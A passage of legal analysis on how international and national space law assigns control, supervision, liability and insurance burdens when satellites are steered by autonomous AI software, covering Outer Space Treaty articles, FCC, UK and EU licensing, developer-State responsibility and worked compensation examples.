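Long asks whether a State of registry gives up its Article VIII control over a satellite when it lets a machine make the decisions. If it does, State C could complain that State A had failed to keep control of its satellite, without having to show who was at fault for the manoeuvre.

Long himself doubts that the claim would be useful because, he writes, no rule requires States to register space objects, so they could avoid Article VIII by leaving intelligent ones off their registers. He overlooks the 1975 Registration Convention, which obliges its parties to register objects they launch into orbit or beyond. States do not always comply, as Iridium 33 showed. But a party that deliberately left a satellite off its register would commit another breach and give up its clearest legal basis for controlling the satellite.

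The bigger difficulty is what "control" means. Article VIII applies to every registered object, including dead satellites and spent rocket stages that nobody can steer. If control required real-time command, Russia would have been in breach from the moment it lost the ability to steer Cosmos 2251, and most countries that operate satellites would have committed similar breaches.

Article VIII also gives the State of registry control over any personnel on board, which supports the same conclusion. An astronaut may change a spacecraft's course without asking anyone on Earth, but the State of registry keeps its control over the spacecraft because its law still applies on board and it can still give the astronaut orders. Similarly, State A keeps legal control over an autonomous satellite as long as it has authority over the satellite and the people who operate it.

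A State can have legal control of a satellite without real-time command, which is the ability to send an instruction that the satellite will carry out. If State A's company moved its control room to State E, employees in State E would send the commands while State A remained the State of registry. A hacker who took over the satellite would have real-time command but no legal authority.

Handing decisions to software therefore does not by itself breach Article VIII. However, legal control has little practical effect if State A orders the company to stop a manoeuvre and the company cannot stop it. This inability is better treated as a failure of supervision under Article VI.

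Long argues that the duty of continuing supervision "strongly implies" that people must oversee or approve at least some of a private spacecraft's decisions. He is right if this means someone must be able to intervene when the consequences are serious. But it does not follow that an official must approve individual manoeuvres, since Article VI has never required that for satellites with human controllers. The State supervises the company's activity, and the company can supervise the software in any way that works.

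### What continuing supervision involves

The treaty does not explain how a State should supervise a company. In a comment on Nelson's article, the legal scholar Márquez Carrasco suggests treating supervision as a duty of due diligence, which States meet by requiring companies to be diligent themselves. Companies would assess their risks, keep internal checks and report openly, and the State would make sure they did. Nelson replied that this describes well how responsibility is layered but does not settle whether a company's acts count as State practice.

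*Risk-Based Model for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Space Activities* (Levchenko, 2026) proposes basing the requirements on how autonomous a system is, how critical its task is, how likely and severe the harm could be, and whether people can oversee it effectively. This avoids the weakness of Li's classification, which depends on autonomy alone. Levchenko also calls for independent testing and for monitoring throughout the system's life.

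For State A's satellite, supervision could work as follows.

To get approval before launch, the company would tell the regulator which decisions the software can make alone, what limits apply, and what the satellite does if it loses contact with the ground. It would also submit its test results, which someone other than the developer would check.

The amount of testing matters. Suppose the regulator will accept a dangerous mistake in no more than 1 of every 100,000 encounters. A fleet at that limit with 10,000 encounters a year would make one such mistake every ten years on average. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the company would need about 300,000 simulated encounters with no dangerous mistakes (3 ÷ 0.00001). The simulations would also have to resemble what the satellite will meet in orbit.

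**Telemetry** is the data a satellite sends back about its condition and actions. A regulator could not usefully read all of it, but could require the company to watch for certain signs, such as a sudden rise in manoeuvres or a growing gap between planned and actual paths, and to send a summary at fixed intervals.

Those intervals need to be short. SpaceX's July 2026 report covered the six months to the end of May. If a fault had appeared on the first day of that period and the company had overlooked it, the regulator would have waited seven months for a report that might reveal it.

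**Incident reports.** The company should report any time the software breaks a limit, even if no damage results. In the example of the crewed station, a pass at 9 kilometres a month earlier would have been a warning that the 10-kilometre limit did not work. If the rule had covered only collisions, the company would not have had to report that pass. The regulator should also be able to see the decision log for the incident.

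A company that updates its satellites' steering software once a month will use 60 versions over five years, and the regulator will have tested only the first. Requiring approval for every version could delay urgent repairs. The regulator could let the company install minor corrections and report them afterwards, but require new tests and prior approval when the company retrains the model or lets the software make new kinds of decisions. The company could then try the new version on a few satellites before installing it on the rest.

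These updates can fall under Article VI even though they happen on the ground. Long notes that even a narrow reading of "activities in outer space" can include work on Earth that relates directly to something happening in space at the same time. Uploading new steering software to a satellite in orbit fits that description well, but training the model two years before launch is a less certain case.

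**Power to order a stop.** If the regulator ordered the company to switch off all automatic manoeuvres, the satellites might lose their protection against collisions. The licence should therefore define a safe condition in advance, such as returning to the previous version of the software or requiring human approval for everything except urgent avoidance. The company also needs someone on duty, including at weekends, who can carry out the order, because a satellite may plan and complete a manoeuvre within hours.

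To meet these duties, the State needs staff who understand the evidence well enough to refuse a licence, but it does not need to run its own control room. Boutin's warning about people who approve a machine's recommendations without being able to assess them applies equally to regulators who approve a company's test results in the same way.

### Licensing rules in late 2026

#### The United States

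Several agencies regulate American space companies. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' radio use. Because almost every satellite needs a radio licence, the FCC also regulates debris and collision risk. It is therefore the agency most likely to see how a company plans to operate a fleet.

The FCC rewrote its licensing rules on 22 July 2026. The new rules, known as Part 100, are in its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the commissioners adopted the order unanimously, although the leading members of the House Science Committee had asked the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, to postpone the vote.

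Part 100 is meant to speed up licensing. Applicants certify that their systems meet standard requirements, and the FCC presumes that an application which complies with its rules is in the public interest. The agency calls this a "default to yes" approach. Its staff look more closely at an application that falls into one of seven categories:

- the applicant could not make a required certification;
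- it wants a waiver of a rule;
- it has foreign owners;
- it seeks access to the American market for a foreign system;
- it wants the status that comes from joining a group of applications for the same frequencies;
- its use of radio frequencies raises particular constraints;
- other federal agencies need to coordinate.

None of these categories depends on whether a human or software steers the satellite, so a company that replaced its human controllers with a learned model would not receive closer review for that reason alone. The FCC's outline of what applicants must submit does not mention AI or autonomy.

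The FCC's default licence now lasts 20 years for most systems. At one update a month, a fleet could go through 240 versions of its steering software in that time, so much of the oversight would depend on what the FCC asks for after it grants the licence. The order contains separate rules on operations, reporting and debris, and FODNews reports that it requires operators to share precise tracking data. Such data would help other operators avoid a satellite but would not show the FCC why the satellite's software chose a particular path.

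Part 100 also creates a licence category for spacecraft that do not keep to an ordinary orbit. The FCC expects it to include vehicles that carry satellites between orbits, some craft that service other satellites, and commercial lunar missions. The agency can apply different operating rules to this category. It would be sensible to introduce autonomy requirements here first, since a servicing craft has to approach another satellite on purpose.

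The FCC is considering further changes, which DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) summarizes. Three of them could affect autonomous systems:

- Companies could ask for a broad "operational envelope" at the start, and change their operations within it without new approval.
- For some changes, a company might only have to notify the FCC, where it now has to apply to modify its licence.
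- Every satellite with an FCC licence might need a control point in the United States.

An envelope could suit autonomous software well if it limited the software's behaviour and required evidence that the limits worked. If it covered only frequencies and orbits, it would work poorly, because a company could change how its satellites make decisions without leaving the envelope. The control point would give American officials a place within their jurisdiction where someone could carry out an order to stop, but how useful it was would depend on whether the people there could override the software.

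Policy is moving towards fewer requirements. *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026) reports that on 30 September the FCC exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules. Faster licensing does not breach Article VI, which leaves States free to choose how they authorize a mission. But a regulator that examines less before launch needs to watch more closely afterwards for its supervision to count as diligent.

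#### Britain

Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 gives the government broad discretion. A licence can allow officials to inspect the company's facilities and test its equipment, require the company to avoid interfering with other countries' space activities, and set conditions on insurance. If a company breaks its licence conditions, the government can direct it to end the activity or dispose of the space object, and can ask a court to enforce the direction.

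The Outer Space Act 1986 now mainly covers what British companies do in space from abroad, while the Space Industry Act 2018 covers activities from the United Kingdom. The 1986 Act does not mention AI, but an official could use its inspection power to examine steering software and its power of direction to have the software switched off. Britain could therefore supervise autonomous satellites closely under the 1986 Act if it wrote suitable licence conditions and hired people who could test the software.

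#### The proposed EU Space Act

The EU is still negotiating a common law for space activities. In November 2026, the European Parliament's industry committee adopted its position by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening talks with member states' governments. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026), the proposal covers safety, including collision risk, cybersecurity, and environmental sustainability. The committee also wants a network for sharing information about threats to space systems. The newspaper's summary does not mention AI or autonomy, but rules on collision risk could still apply to automated satellites as they would to human-controlled ones.

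Under the law, companies from outside the EU could gain access to its market if the EU decided that their own country's rules were equivalent. The committee wants each such decision to last four years, with a possible one-year extension, and to depend on whether European companies have similar access to the other country's market.

Faleti (2026), in *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach*, reported on 30 November that American officials had challenged both the law's reach beyond the EU and the demand for reciprocity. If negotiators keep the committee's time limit, the EU would have to reconsider American rules at least every five years. It could then ask whether a 20-year licence and a company's own certifications amount to continuing supervision of software that may have changed many times since the last decision.

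## Which State answers: the launcher's, the operator's or the software developer's?

A licence binds the company that operates a satellite, but the engineers who write its steering software may work in another country, for a firm that the licensing State cannot inspect. In an example from the International Institute of Space Law, the operator of a communications satellite is in State A. A company in State B developed the satellite's AI and still maintains it. The satellite also depends on a cloud server in State C and a data centre in State D. Suppose too that the operator is a private company and that it bought a launch from the territory of State E. (Apart from State A, these are not the countries involved in the collision with the weather satellite.)

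The AI then makes a mistake, and the satellite damages State F's property. Which State answers depends on which article of the Outer Space Treaty State F relies on.

| State | Link to the satellite | Responsible under Article VI? | Liable under Article VII and the Liability Convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its company operates the satellite and bought the launch | Yes | Yes, on the prevailing view that the company's purchase counts as the State's |
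| B | Its company developed and maintains the AI | Disputed | No |
| C | The cloud server is there | Probably not | No |
| D | The data centre is there | Probably not | No |
| E | The launch took place there | For the launch, but probably not for what the satellite does later | Yes |

### Why the developer's State is not a launching State

Li points out that State B did not procure the satellite's launch. Its company supplied a component, and the Liability Convention does not mention States that supply or procure the AI on board.

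One possible exception arises from the Liability Convention, formally the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), whose definition of a space object includes component parts. If State B's company had paid to send its own computer up on the satellite, State F could argue that State B procured the launch of a space object. Selling software to the operator is much further from procuring a launch, and Japan's negotiators thought that even manufacturing the spacecraft was not enough. The argument is weaker still for an update sent to the satellite by radio, because nobody launched it.

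Suppose a faulty update from a company in State B brings the satellite down on a warehouse in State F. State F can claim compensation for the full loss from State A or State E. Whichever pays can seek a contribution under Article V of the Convention, but only from "other participants in the joint launching". State B is not one of them, so it owes nothing under the Convention even though its company wrote the update. State A's operator would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

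State F would be in a worse position if the satellite had hit another satellite, because it would need to prove fault by a launching State or by "persons for whom it is responsible". The operator may have chosen and tested the software carefully, while the developer hid a defect. State F could argue that State A is responsible for everyone who takes part in its national activity, including foreign suppliers. State A would reply that the developer is not its national and works outside its jurisdiction. The developer's own country is not a launching State, so if State A is right, no launching State is responsible for the only party at fault.

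Li thinks State F might then have no effective remedy. It could bring a claim against State B under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but the treaty has no procedure for filing claims or setting compensation. General international law does require compensation for wrongful acts, so the claim might still succeed. But State F could not use the Convention's Claims Commission, and it would first have to show that State B is responsible.

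The working group also asks what would happen if an AI system arranged a launch itself, for example by deciding that a fleet needs another satellite, ordering one from a manufacturer, buying the launch and picking the date. The group recommends national legislation to prepare for this. The simplest answer under the existing definition is that the company that gave the agent authority to buy has procured the launch, wherever the agent's developers live, just as it would have if an employee had signed the contract.

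### The case for the developer's State

Wedenig, a member of the working group, argues in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that State B can and should be responsible under Article VI. He starts from the view, which he finds widely shared among space lawyers, that work done on Earth counts as an activity in outer space if it is primarily and intentionally directed towards the space environment. Writing specialized software for spacecraft meets this test.

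Wedenig then has to show that the activity is "national". He thinks it is, because State B has jurisdiction and control over the company on its territory. He also considers State B the appropriate State, since no other country can effectively authorize the developer and supervise its work. In his view, the drafters of Article VI made States answer for private companies because they wanted responsibility to be broad, and leaving developers out would defeat that purpose.

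State B would then have to license companies that write spacecraft software and continue to supervise them. Wedenig writes that States do not yet have adequate laws for this. He adds in a footnote that engineers in several countries may work on the same program, which could make several States responsible.

Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, find the wording of Article VI open enough to include the developer's State, which they consider generally the best placed to control how the software is developed.

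The argument about supervision is true, but it would apply to almost any supplier. Thrusters are also made for space, and only the country where the thruster factory stands can send inspectors into it. A satellite with parts from twelve countries could then have twelve responsible States. State A also has more influence over a foreign developer than Wedenig allows. It can refuse to license the operator unless the developer agrees by contract to hand over its test results and keep records.

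### The case for the operator's State

The working group describes the opposite view, in which developing an autonomous navigation system is an activity on Earth, and installing it in a satellite is like installing a propulsion system, solar panels or a camera. On this view, State B's company makes a component and does not carry out its own space activity.

The group considers that using AI, by contrast, has the same legal character as the activity it supports, so using collision-avoidance software is part of operating the satellite. State A answers for it, just as it would if people made the decisions. Martin and Freeland likewise write that the appropriate State must authorize and supervise private missions even when they use AI agents.

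The group's other reason for preferring the operator is that the operator controls the satellite and its mission, so it can best manage the risk. The developer may not know, for example, that the operator has moved the satellite to a more crowded orbit.

The members could not agree on which State was the appropriate one. One thought State B could be responsible if developing software for space is a national activity in outer space, and stressed that State B was probably the only country able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others chose the State that deploys, controls and operates the satellite. But they contrasted that State with one that "merely provides the servers", so their argument excludes States C and D more clearly than it excludes State B.

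United Nations practice gives some support to holding the operator's State responsible. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008) advise that after a joint launch, each object should go on the register of the State "responsible for the operation of the space object" under Article VI. This is only a recommendation about registration, but it links Article VI to operation. It also leaves room for another State to be responsible for a different activity.

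That suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Article VI refers to "the appropriate State Party" in the singular, but operating a satellite and maintaining its software can be two activities, each with its own appropriate State. On the traditional reading of Article VI, State A would then answer for a careless operator and State B for a careless developer. It is still unsettled when a developer's work is close enough to space to count as a space activity.

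### Models that nobody made for space

Wedenig answers that the software must be primarily intended for space. This test works well for a navigation program written for one type of satellite, but not for a general-purpose model.

Li describes CIMON-2, a robot that assists astronauts on the International Space Station and relies on IBM's Watson. IBM sold Watson to businesses on Earth, so its development was not primarily directed towards space. Under Wedenig's test, the United States, as the developer's State, would not be responsible for Watson. Adapting Watson for the robot might still count as a space activity, and the State of whoever adapted it could then be responsible.

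This rule can have perverse results. A State is responsible for a model that a small firm trains on thousands of simulated close approaches between space objects, but not for a large firm's chatbot that is installed in a satellite after a week of testing, although the chatbot is more likely to fail. A developer could also avoid the rule by selling the same navigation software for ships and drones as well as satellites.

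Specialized software may also be built on a general model. If State B's company retrains a model from a third country for use in satellites, Wedenig's test would make State B responsible, but not the third country. That is reasonable for mistakes in the retraining. But the defect may be in the original model, which State B's officials cannot inspect any more easily than State A's can. No single country can supervise all the development of software made in stages like this.

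Treating AI as a component makes general-purpose models easier to deal with. State A answers for the operator's decision to use one, whatever the developer intended, and can demand more evidence of safety because the model was not made for the job. The drawback is that State B has no duty even if its company helps run the satellite every day.

### Updates after launch

A company that makes cameras usually has no further influence on the satellite after delivery. A software developer may be able to change how the satellite behaves years later, and the comparison with a component becomes less convincing the more directly it can do so. Three common arrangements would lead to different answers:

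- The developer sends a new version to the operator, whose staff test it and upload it. The operator chose to use it, so State A answers for that choice. The developer is still only a supplier.
- The developer uploads the new version to the satellite itself. This is an action on a spacecraft in orbit, and hard to describe as a purely terrestrial activity. State B should answer for the upload, and State A for allowing it without proper checks.
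- The model runs on the ground, and the satellite sends it data and receives instructions. If the developer runs this service and knows what it is for, it takes part in operating the satellite. State B should then be responsible even if the model was not made for space.

A better test would therefore be whether the developer knowingly keeps the power to change or direct a spacecraft, rather than whether it wrote the software for space. This would cover the developer of a general-purpose model if it has such access, but not a specialist firm that delivered a program and had no further involvement. It would also give State B something definite to supervise, because officials can find out which of their companies have access to spacecraft. No court or treaty has adopted this test, but it fits the wording of Article VI, which concerns activities rather than products.

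In the one remaining case, a developer replaces its general model for all its customers without knowing that one of them uses it to steer satellites. It would be hard to argue that the developer is carrying out a space activity, but the satellites might behave differently after the change. State A can prevent this by requiring the operator, as a condition of its licence, to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

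If the model runs on a server in State C and uses data stored in State D, those two States have a much weaker connection to the satellite. The owners of these computers rent them to anyone, so their business is not primarily directed towards space, and they do not control the satellite. A cloud company may also move a customer's work to another country within minutes. If responsibility moved with it, State C might not know that it had a satellite to supervise.

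The working group asks whether a host State could still face a claim if the server failed or a hacker took control of the AI. The Liability Convention gives no basis for such a claim, since hosting a server is not launching anything. But States have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another State, which the International Court of Justice recognized in the Corfu Channel case. If State C's authorities knew about the hacker and did nothing, State F could hold State C responsible for not acting.

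### When the satellite changes hands

If State A's company sells the orbiting satellite to a company in State G, States A and E remain launching States, because that status depends on who took part in the launch.

The rule protects victims. Without it, an owner whose failing satellite was about to re-enter could sell it to a company in a country that never joined the Convention. People on the ground would then have no launching State to claim from.

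State G becomes responsible under Article VI for its company's activities, but it cannot register the satellite because it is not a launching State. *Change of Ownership, Change of Registry?* (Hörl and Hermida, 2003) lists such transfers among the weaknesses critics see in the Registration Convention. As a partial remedy, the UN General Assembly suggests that the State of registry, together with the appropriate State, could report the date of the change, the new owner or operator, and any change in the satellite's orbit or function. This assumes that the two may be different countries after a sale. According to the working group, however, most authors consider the appropriate State to be at least the one with jurisdiction over the object, normally the State of registry. After a sale, that State may have no practical authority over the company flying the satellite.

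Permanent status as a launching State helps State F most if the satellite falls on its territory, because States A and E must then pay without proof of fault. It helps less if the damage happens in orbit. If the buyer installs an untested update and the satellite hits a satellite belonging to State F, State A can argue that the buyer is not a person for whom it is responsible. State G is responsible for the buyer but is not a launching State, so State F could be left with a claim against State G under Article VI and no right to a Claims Commission.

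The working group proposes that liability for what the AI does should pass to the new operator when ownership changes. This is fair to the seller, who can no longer switch the system off or refuse an update. The group also wants contracts to set out what the operator and the developer must each do. States A and G could already agree that State G will reimburse State A, since Article XXIII of the Convention allows States to supplement its rules by agreement.

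State A should remain liable, because State G might be unable to pay or might not have joined the Convention. Making State G liable in addition to States A and E would be safer. Ownership is also a poor way to identify who controls the risk. A leasing company may own a satellite that someone else operates, and a developer may own the copyright in the software while the operator owns the spacecraft. A rule based on who operates the spacecraft would avoid both problems.

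### Should "launching State" include whoever controls the AI?

Li would amend the Liability Convention so that a State which procures or controls the AI that runs a satellite's autonomous operations also counts as a launching State. He would also extend the term to private companies. In the example, State F could then claim from State B and its developer as well as from States A and E.

For a collision in orbit, this would fill a gap by letting State F bring a claim against the country whose company was careless and, if negotiations failed, demand a Claims Commission. State B would also have a financial reason to supervise developers with access to spacecraft. For damage on the ground, State F can already recover everything from State A or State E, so those two States would benefit most, because they could make State B share the cost.

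But calling State B a launching State could hurt its citizens, because the Convention excludes damage to a launching State's nationals. If the satellite fell on a house in State B today, State B could claim against States A and E on the owner's behalf. Under Li's definition, the exclusion might block that claim because a company in State B had written the software. If satellites around the world used American models, Americans could lose the Convention's protection against most of them. Li describes this exclusion as a loophole that grows as more launching States take part in a mission. An amendment could avoid widening the loophole by holding State B liable without calling it a launching State.

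Li's extension to private companies is harder to defend. He expects the objection that treaties bind only States, and replies that the law of the sea already forbids companies from claiming parts of the deep seabed. But forbidding a company from claiming territory is much simpler than making it pay compensation, because the Liability Convention's claims procedure is for governments and a company can go bankrupt before a case ends.

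Article XXII of the Convention offers a model for holding a body that is not a State liable. An intergovernmental organization can accept the Convention's rights and obligations if most of its member States are parties to both the Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. A victim must claim from the organization first. If it has not paid the agreed sum within six months, the victim can turn to the member States that are parties to the Convention. An amendment could treat companies similarly. A developer would pay first, and its home State would pay if the developer did not, so the victim would not bear the risk of the developer's bankruptcy.

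Any such amendment would be difficult to adopt. Under Article XXV, it would take effect only once a majority of the parties had accepted it, and even then it would bind only the States that had accepted it. A country with a large AI industry could refuse, and State F would have no new claim against it.

Wedenig (2025), in *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, would rely on general international law instead of an amendment, though State F would still have to show that State B was responsible for a breach. States A and B could settle the matter between themselves sooner by agreeing that State B will supervise the developer and share the cost of any damage its software causes. State A could encourage State B to sign by refusing to license satellites that give a foreign developer direct access until such an agreement is in place.

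## Who pays within a country: operators, developers, insurers and the State

After State A compensates a foreign victim, it will usually want to recover the money from the company that flew the satellite. The Liability Convention gives it no right to do that. How much the company pays depends on State A's own law, the company's insurance and its contracts with suppliers.

### How a government recovers what it paid

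Several countries have recourse laws, which let the government make an operator repay compensation that the government has paid abroad. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) lists Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates among them, along with the EU members Sweden, the Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium and Austria. Governments often cap what the operator owes, because a small company could not survive an unlimited claim and would struggle to insure against one.

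Britain changed its liability caps twice in 2026. Under its older law, a launch licence could limit what the company owed the government but did not have to. The UK Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025* made a limit compulsory from 18 February 2026. At that point the limit for launches was €60 million (about $71 million), according to ISS Tracker's *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market*. The government's own liability to other countries remains unlimited.

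The UK government's *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2026) sets out three limits on what satellite operators would owe the government, for licence applications received after 1 December 2026. The default is £50 million. The lower limits, £20 million and zero, are meant to reward operators that do well on security and sustainability. An operator with a zero limit would owe the government nothing, even if another country claimed hundreds of millions. That rewards good planning before launch but weakens the financial penalty for carelessness afterwards, for example when the operator updates its steering software. However, guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, allows for cases where a limit on liability will not apply.

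Britain also requires operators to carry liability insurance while their satellites are in orbit, which only a few countries do, according to the insurance broker Gallagher (2026). The amount depends on the mission's risk (*Operating an orbital object in the UK*, by the law firm CMS).

The United States concentrates on launches and re-entries, under rules in the U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services* and the two sections after it. A company with a launch or re-entry licence must insure against the "maximum probable loss", or show that it could pay that amount itself. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the figure for each operation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), this is the largest loss that officials reasonably expect, so an accident could cause greater losses. The law caps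 the required insurance at $500 million for claims by outsiders and $100 million for damage to government property, or at the most the world market offers at reasonable cost, if that is less.

The policy must also protect the American government, so the insurer pays first if another country brings a claim over a launch accident. Above the insured amount, the government covers up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress supplies the money. *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy* (Worthy, 2025) cites an official estimate that this came to $3.1 billion in 2017 dollars. The company bears any loss beyond that, and the government does not pay for a licensee's wilful misconduct. The arrangement was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that the final text of a defence bill extended it to September 2028.

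The insurance and the government cover apply only to damage that results from the licensed launch or re-entry, so they are little help when a satellite steers into another one two years after launch. The United States is missing from Perry's list of countries with recourse laws. If it had to compensate State C for such a collision, it would need another legal basis to recover the money from the operator.

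In France, the operator is strictly liable to third parties, who need not prove fault, and the government pays claims above a set limit. According to Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*, the French State also takes the operator's place one year after the operator has met its licensing obligations. This handover may suit a dead satellite that nobody can influence, but it suits autonomous software less well, because an operator that is still updating its satellite should have a financial reason to be careful.

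In *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation for the Future*, Bratu and Freeland examine how the space laws of the Netherlands, Indonesia, Australia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would deal with AI. They argue that national law matters more as humans have less control over spacecraft, and they recommend rules for missions with people "out of the loop".

The study, presented in September 2022 and printed in 2024, draws on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act and on a 2020 European Parliament resolution about liability for AI. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with many changes, so any recommendation based on the draft needs checking against the final text. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The Act regulates how companies build and use AI but does not set rules on who compensates victims.

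Autonomy complicates the State's recourse against an operator less than it complicates the question of fault for damage in orbit. Under the laws Perry describes, the government recovers compensation from the operator whose activity caused the damage, and the operator is still carrying out that activity when software makes the decisions.

### An £80 million claim

Suppose State A has adopted Britain's new limits for satellites, and its company has the default limit of £50 million. The company bought its re-entry program from an AI supplier. The program chooses a bad descent path, and a fuel tank starts a fire at a port in State D that destroys £80 million of property.

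State D claims £80 million from State A and does not have to prove fault. State A had agreed with State B, which hosted the launch, to bear the whole loss, so it pays in full. It then demands reimbursement from its company, whose liability is limited to £50 million. Taxpayers in State A bear the other £30 million.

The company's liability policy covers all but the first £1 million of the £50 million. The insurer pays £49 million and takes over the company's right to sue whoever caused the loss. Investigators find that the supplier's engineers skipped a test that would have exposed the problem. But the supplier's contract limits its liability to £2 million, roughly what the company paid for the program. The insurer can claim no more than the company could have, so it recovers £2 million.

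The supplier was the careless party, but it pays only 2.5% of the loss. Other contracts would divide the loss differently:

| Arrangement | State A's taxpayers | Operator | Insurer | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's liability limited to £2 million | £30m | £1m | £47m | £2m |
| Same, but the policy also protects the supplier | £30m | £1m | £49m | £0 |
| Same as the first row, but the policy excludes software failures | £30m | £48m | £0 | £2m |
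| Same exclusion, and the operator can pay only £10 million of its own money | £68m | £10m | £0 | £2m |
| Operator's limit is zero | £80m | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The second row resembles American practice. The insurance for a licensed launch or re-entry must cover the licensee's contractors, subcontractors and customers, as well as the customers' contractors and subcontractors. An AI supplier could easily be one of these. Insurers generally cannot sue someone they have insured against the same loss, so the supplier would pay nothing.

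American licences also require mutual waivers of claims. Each company involved in a launch agrees to bear its own losses and those of its employees, whoever caused them. If a supplier's guidance program destroys the rocket and a satellite on board, the rocket company and the satellite's owner each bear their own loss, and the supplier pays them nothing. The waivers limit lawsuits after a failed launch, and each company can insure its own property. The law requires them only for licensed launches and re-entries, so the parties must agree on their own terms for a satellite already in orbit.

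Suppliers can reasonably defend these limits. A firm that earns £2 million from a program cannot take on an £80 million risk unless it charges far more. The operator also decided where to use the program and could have tested it. The argument is weaker if the supplier hid a failed test, because the operator could not have allowed for a danger it didn't know about. Operators should therefore insist that the limit does not apply to concealment.

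The limit binds only the parties to the contract and anyone who takes over their rights. If the port's owner has not yet received compensation, it could sue the supplier directly for the full loss. According to Perry, manufacturers of space vehicles and their components are strictly liable for defects under American law. The owner would have to persuade the court that a program counts as a product, which would be easier under the EU's new product liability rules. State A could also try to sue the supplier, but its only loss is the money it paid to State D, and common-law courts restrict claims for purely financial losses.

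A supplier to the American government may have another defence. Contractors can be immune if they built equipment to reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved, although lawyers disagree about whether this covers civilian equipment. A program that follows fixed rules could qualify if officials had approved the rules. The defence would be harder to apply to a learned model, because the specifications might require only that the satellite come down safely, leaving the supplier to decide how to train the model.

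### How insurers treat autonomous spacecraft

The law firm Taylor Wessing predicted in 2025 that insurers would find highly autonomous missions difficult to cover, because nobody knows what counts as fault when a machine makes the decision. It warned that insurers might charge prohibitive premiums or refuse cover outright. This was a forecast and did not describe changes insurers had already made to their policies.

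Insurers have had other reasons to raise their prices. Chen and colleagues report that insurers lost about $800 million when two communications satellites, Viasat-3 and Inmarsat-6 F2, failed in orbit in 2023. Launch premiums rose sharply afterwards. The Spanish satellite SpainSat NG2 led to claims of about $400 million in late 2025. In China, a group of insurers that began sharing space risks in March 2025 provided $1.5 billion of cover in its first year.

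Worthy describes space policies as "all risk", which normally means they cover any cause of loss they do not expressly exclude, so they would cover software failures by default. She adds that insurers worry mainly about collisions with debris and less about people on the ground.

Taylor Wessing's reasoning is also incomplete. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable, so it may pay less if fault is hard to establish. It could still spend a lot on lawyers and would dislike not knowing how a tribunal will rule. Insurance on the satellite itself does not depend on fault, and its price depends on how often satellites fail.

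A more serious problem is that every satellite in a fleet may run the same program. Suppose a company owns 1,000 satellites worth £1 million each. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, the insurer can expect to pay about £1 million a year. If a bad update has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying the whole fleet, the average is still £1 million a year, but the insurer must be ready to pay £1 billion at once, so it will charge more or refuse to insure the fleet. Chen and colleagues consider such linked losses the main threat to space insurance, though they do not single out software as the cause.

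Insurers could require operators to try each update on a few satellites first. According to Chen and colleagues, insurers already ask operators about their use of tracking data and their plans for disposing of satellites. They could also ask for test results and decision logs.

If insurers started to exclude autonomous software, American taxpayers might bear part of the risk. Under a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, the government pays launch and re-entry claims that the required insurance does not cover because of a "usual" exclusion, even if losses do not exceed the required insurance amount. An exclusion is usual only if companies cannot buy cover for that risk at reasonable rates.

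### The house in Florida

On 8 March 2024, a 0.7-kilogram piece of metal about ten centimetres long fell through the roof of the Otero family's house in Naples, Florida. The family's 19-year-old son was in the next room but not hurt. The metal came from a 2.6-tonne pallet of old batteries. Controllers in Houston had released the pallet from the International Space Station three years earlier, and NASA had said it would burn up harmlessly.

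The Liability Convention does not cover harm to a launching State's own nationals, so the family had to claim under American law. According to Insurance Journal (2024), they submitted a claim to NASA for more than $80,000, covering uninsured property losses, interrupted business, mental anguish and the cost of getting help. This was not a lawsuit, though some newspapers called it one, and no court ever ruled on the claim.

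Worthy, the family's lawyer, argued that NASA should pay without proof of fault, as the United States would have to if the debris had hit a house abroad. Pultarova and Wang (2024), in *NASA's Space Trash Hit a Florida Home. The Family is Suing*, reported that she asked the agency not to treat Americans worse than foreigners. Alternatively, she argued that NASA had been negligent, since debris does not normally come through a roof unless somebody has been careless.

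NASA offered to settle on 22 November 2024, and the family accepted. It paid $44,151.22 in total to the family and their home insurer, which had already paid for repairs. That total, including the insurer's share, was at most 55% of what the family had asked for. Worthy calls it the first payment on a space debris claim in American history. The settlement gives later victims a figure to cite in negotiations, but it did not resolve whether they must prove fault.

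If the family had gone to court, they would have relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the American government for the negligence of its employees. Perry explains that such cases are difficult because the victim must prove negligence and cannot sue over decisions that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Courts have applied this immunity to the certification of aircraft, and Perry expects them to treat space licences the same way. The immunity does not apply when an official ignores a mandatory rule.

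Autonomous software would make a case like the Oteros' harder. People decided to release the pallet, so the family could examine their reasons. If a program had chosen when to release it, the family would have had to find a government employee who was careless in buying, testing or supervising the program. The choice to automate would probably count as discretionary, but skipping a test that NASA's rules required probably would not. Clear testing rules would therefore help victims as well as engineers.

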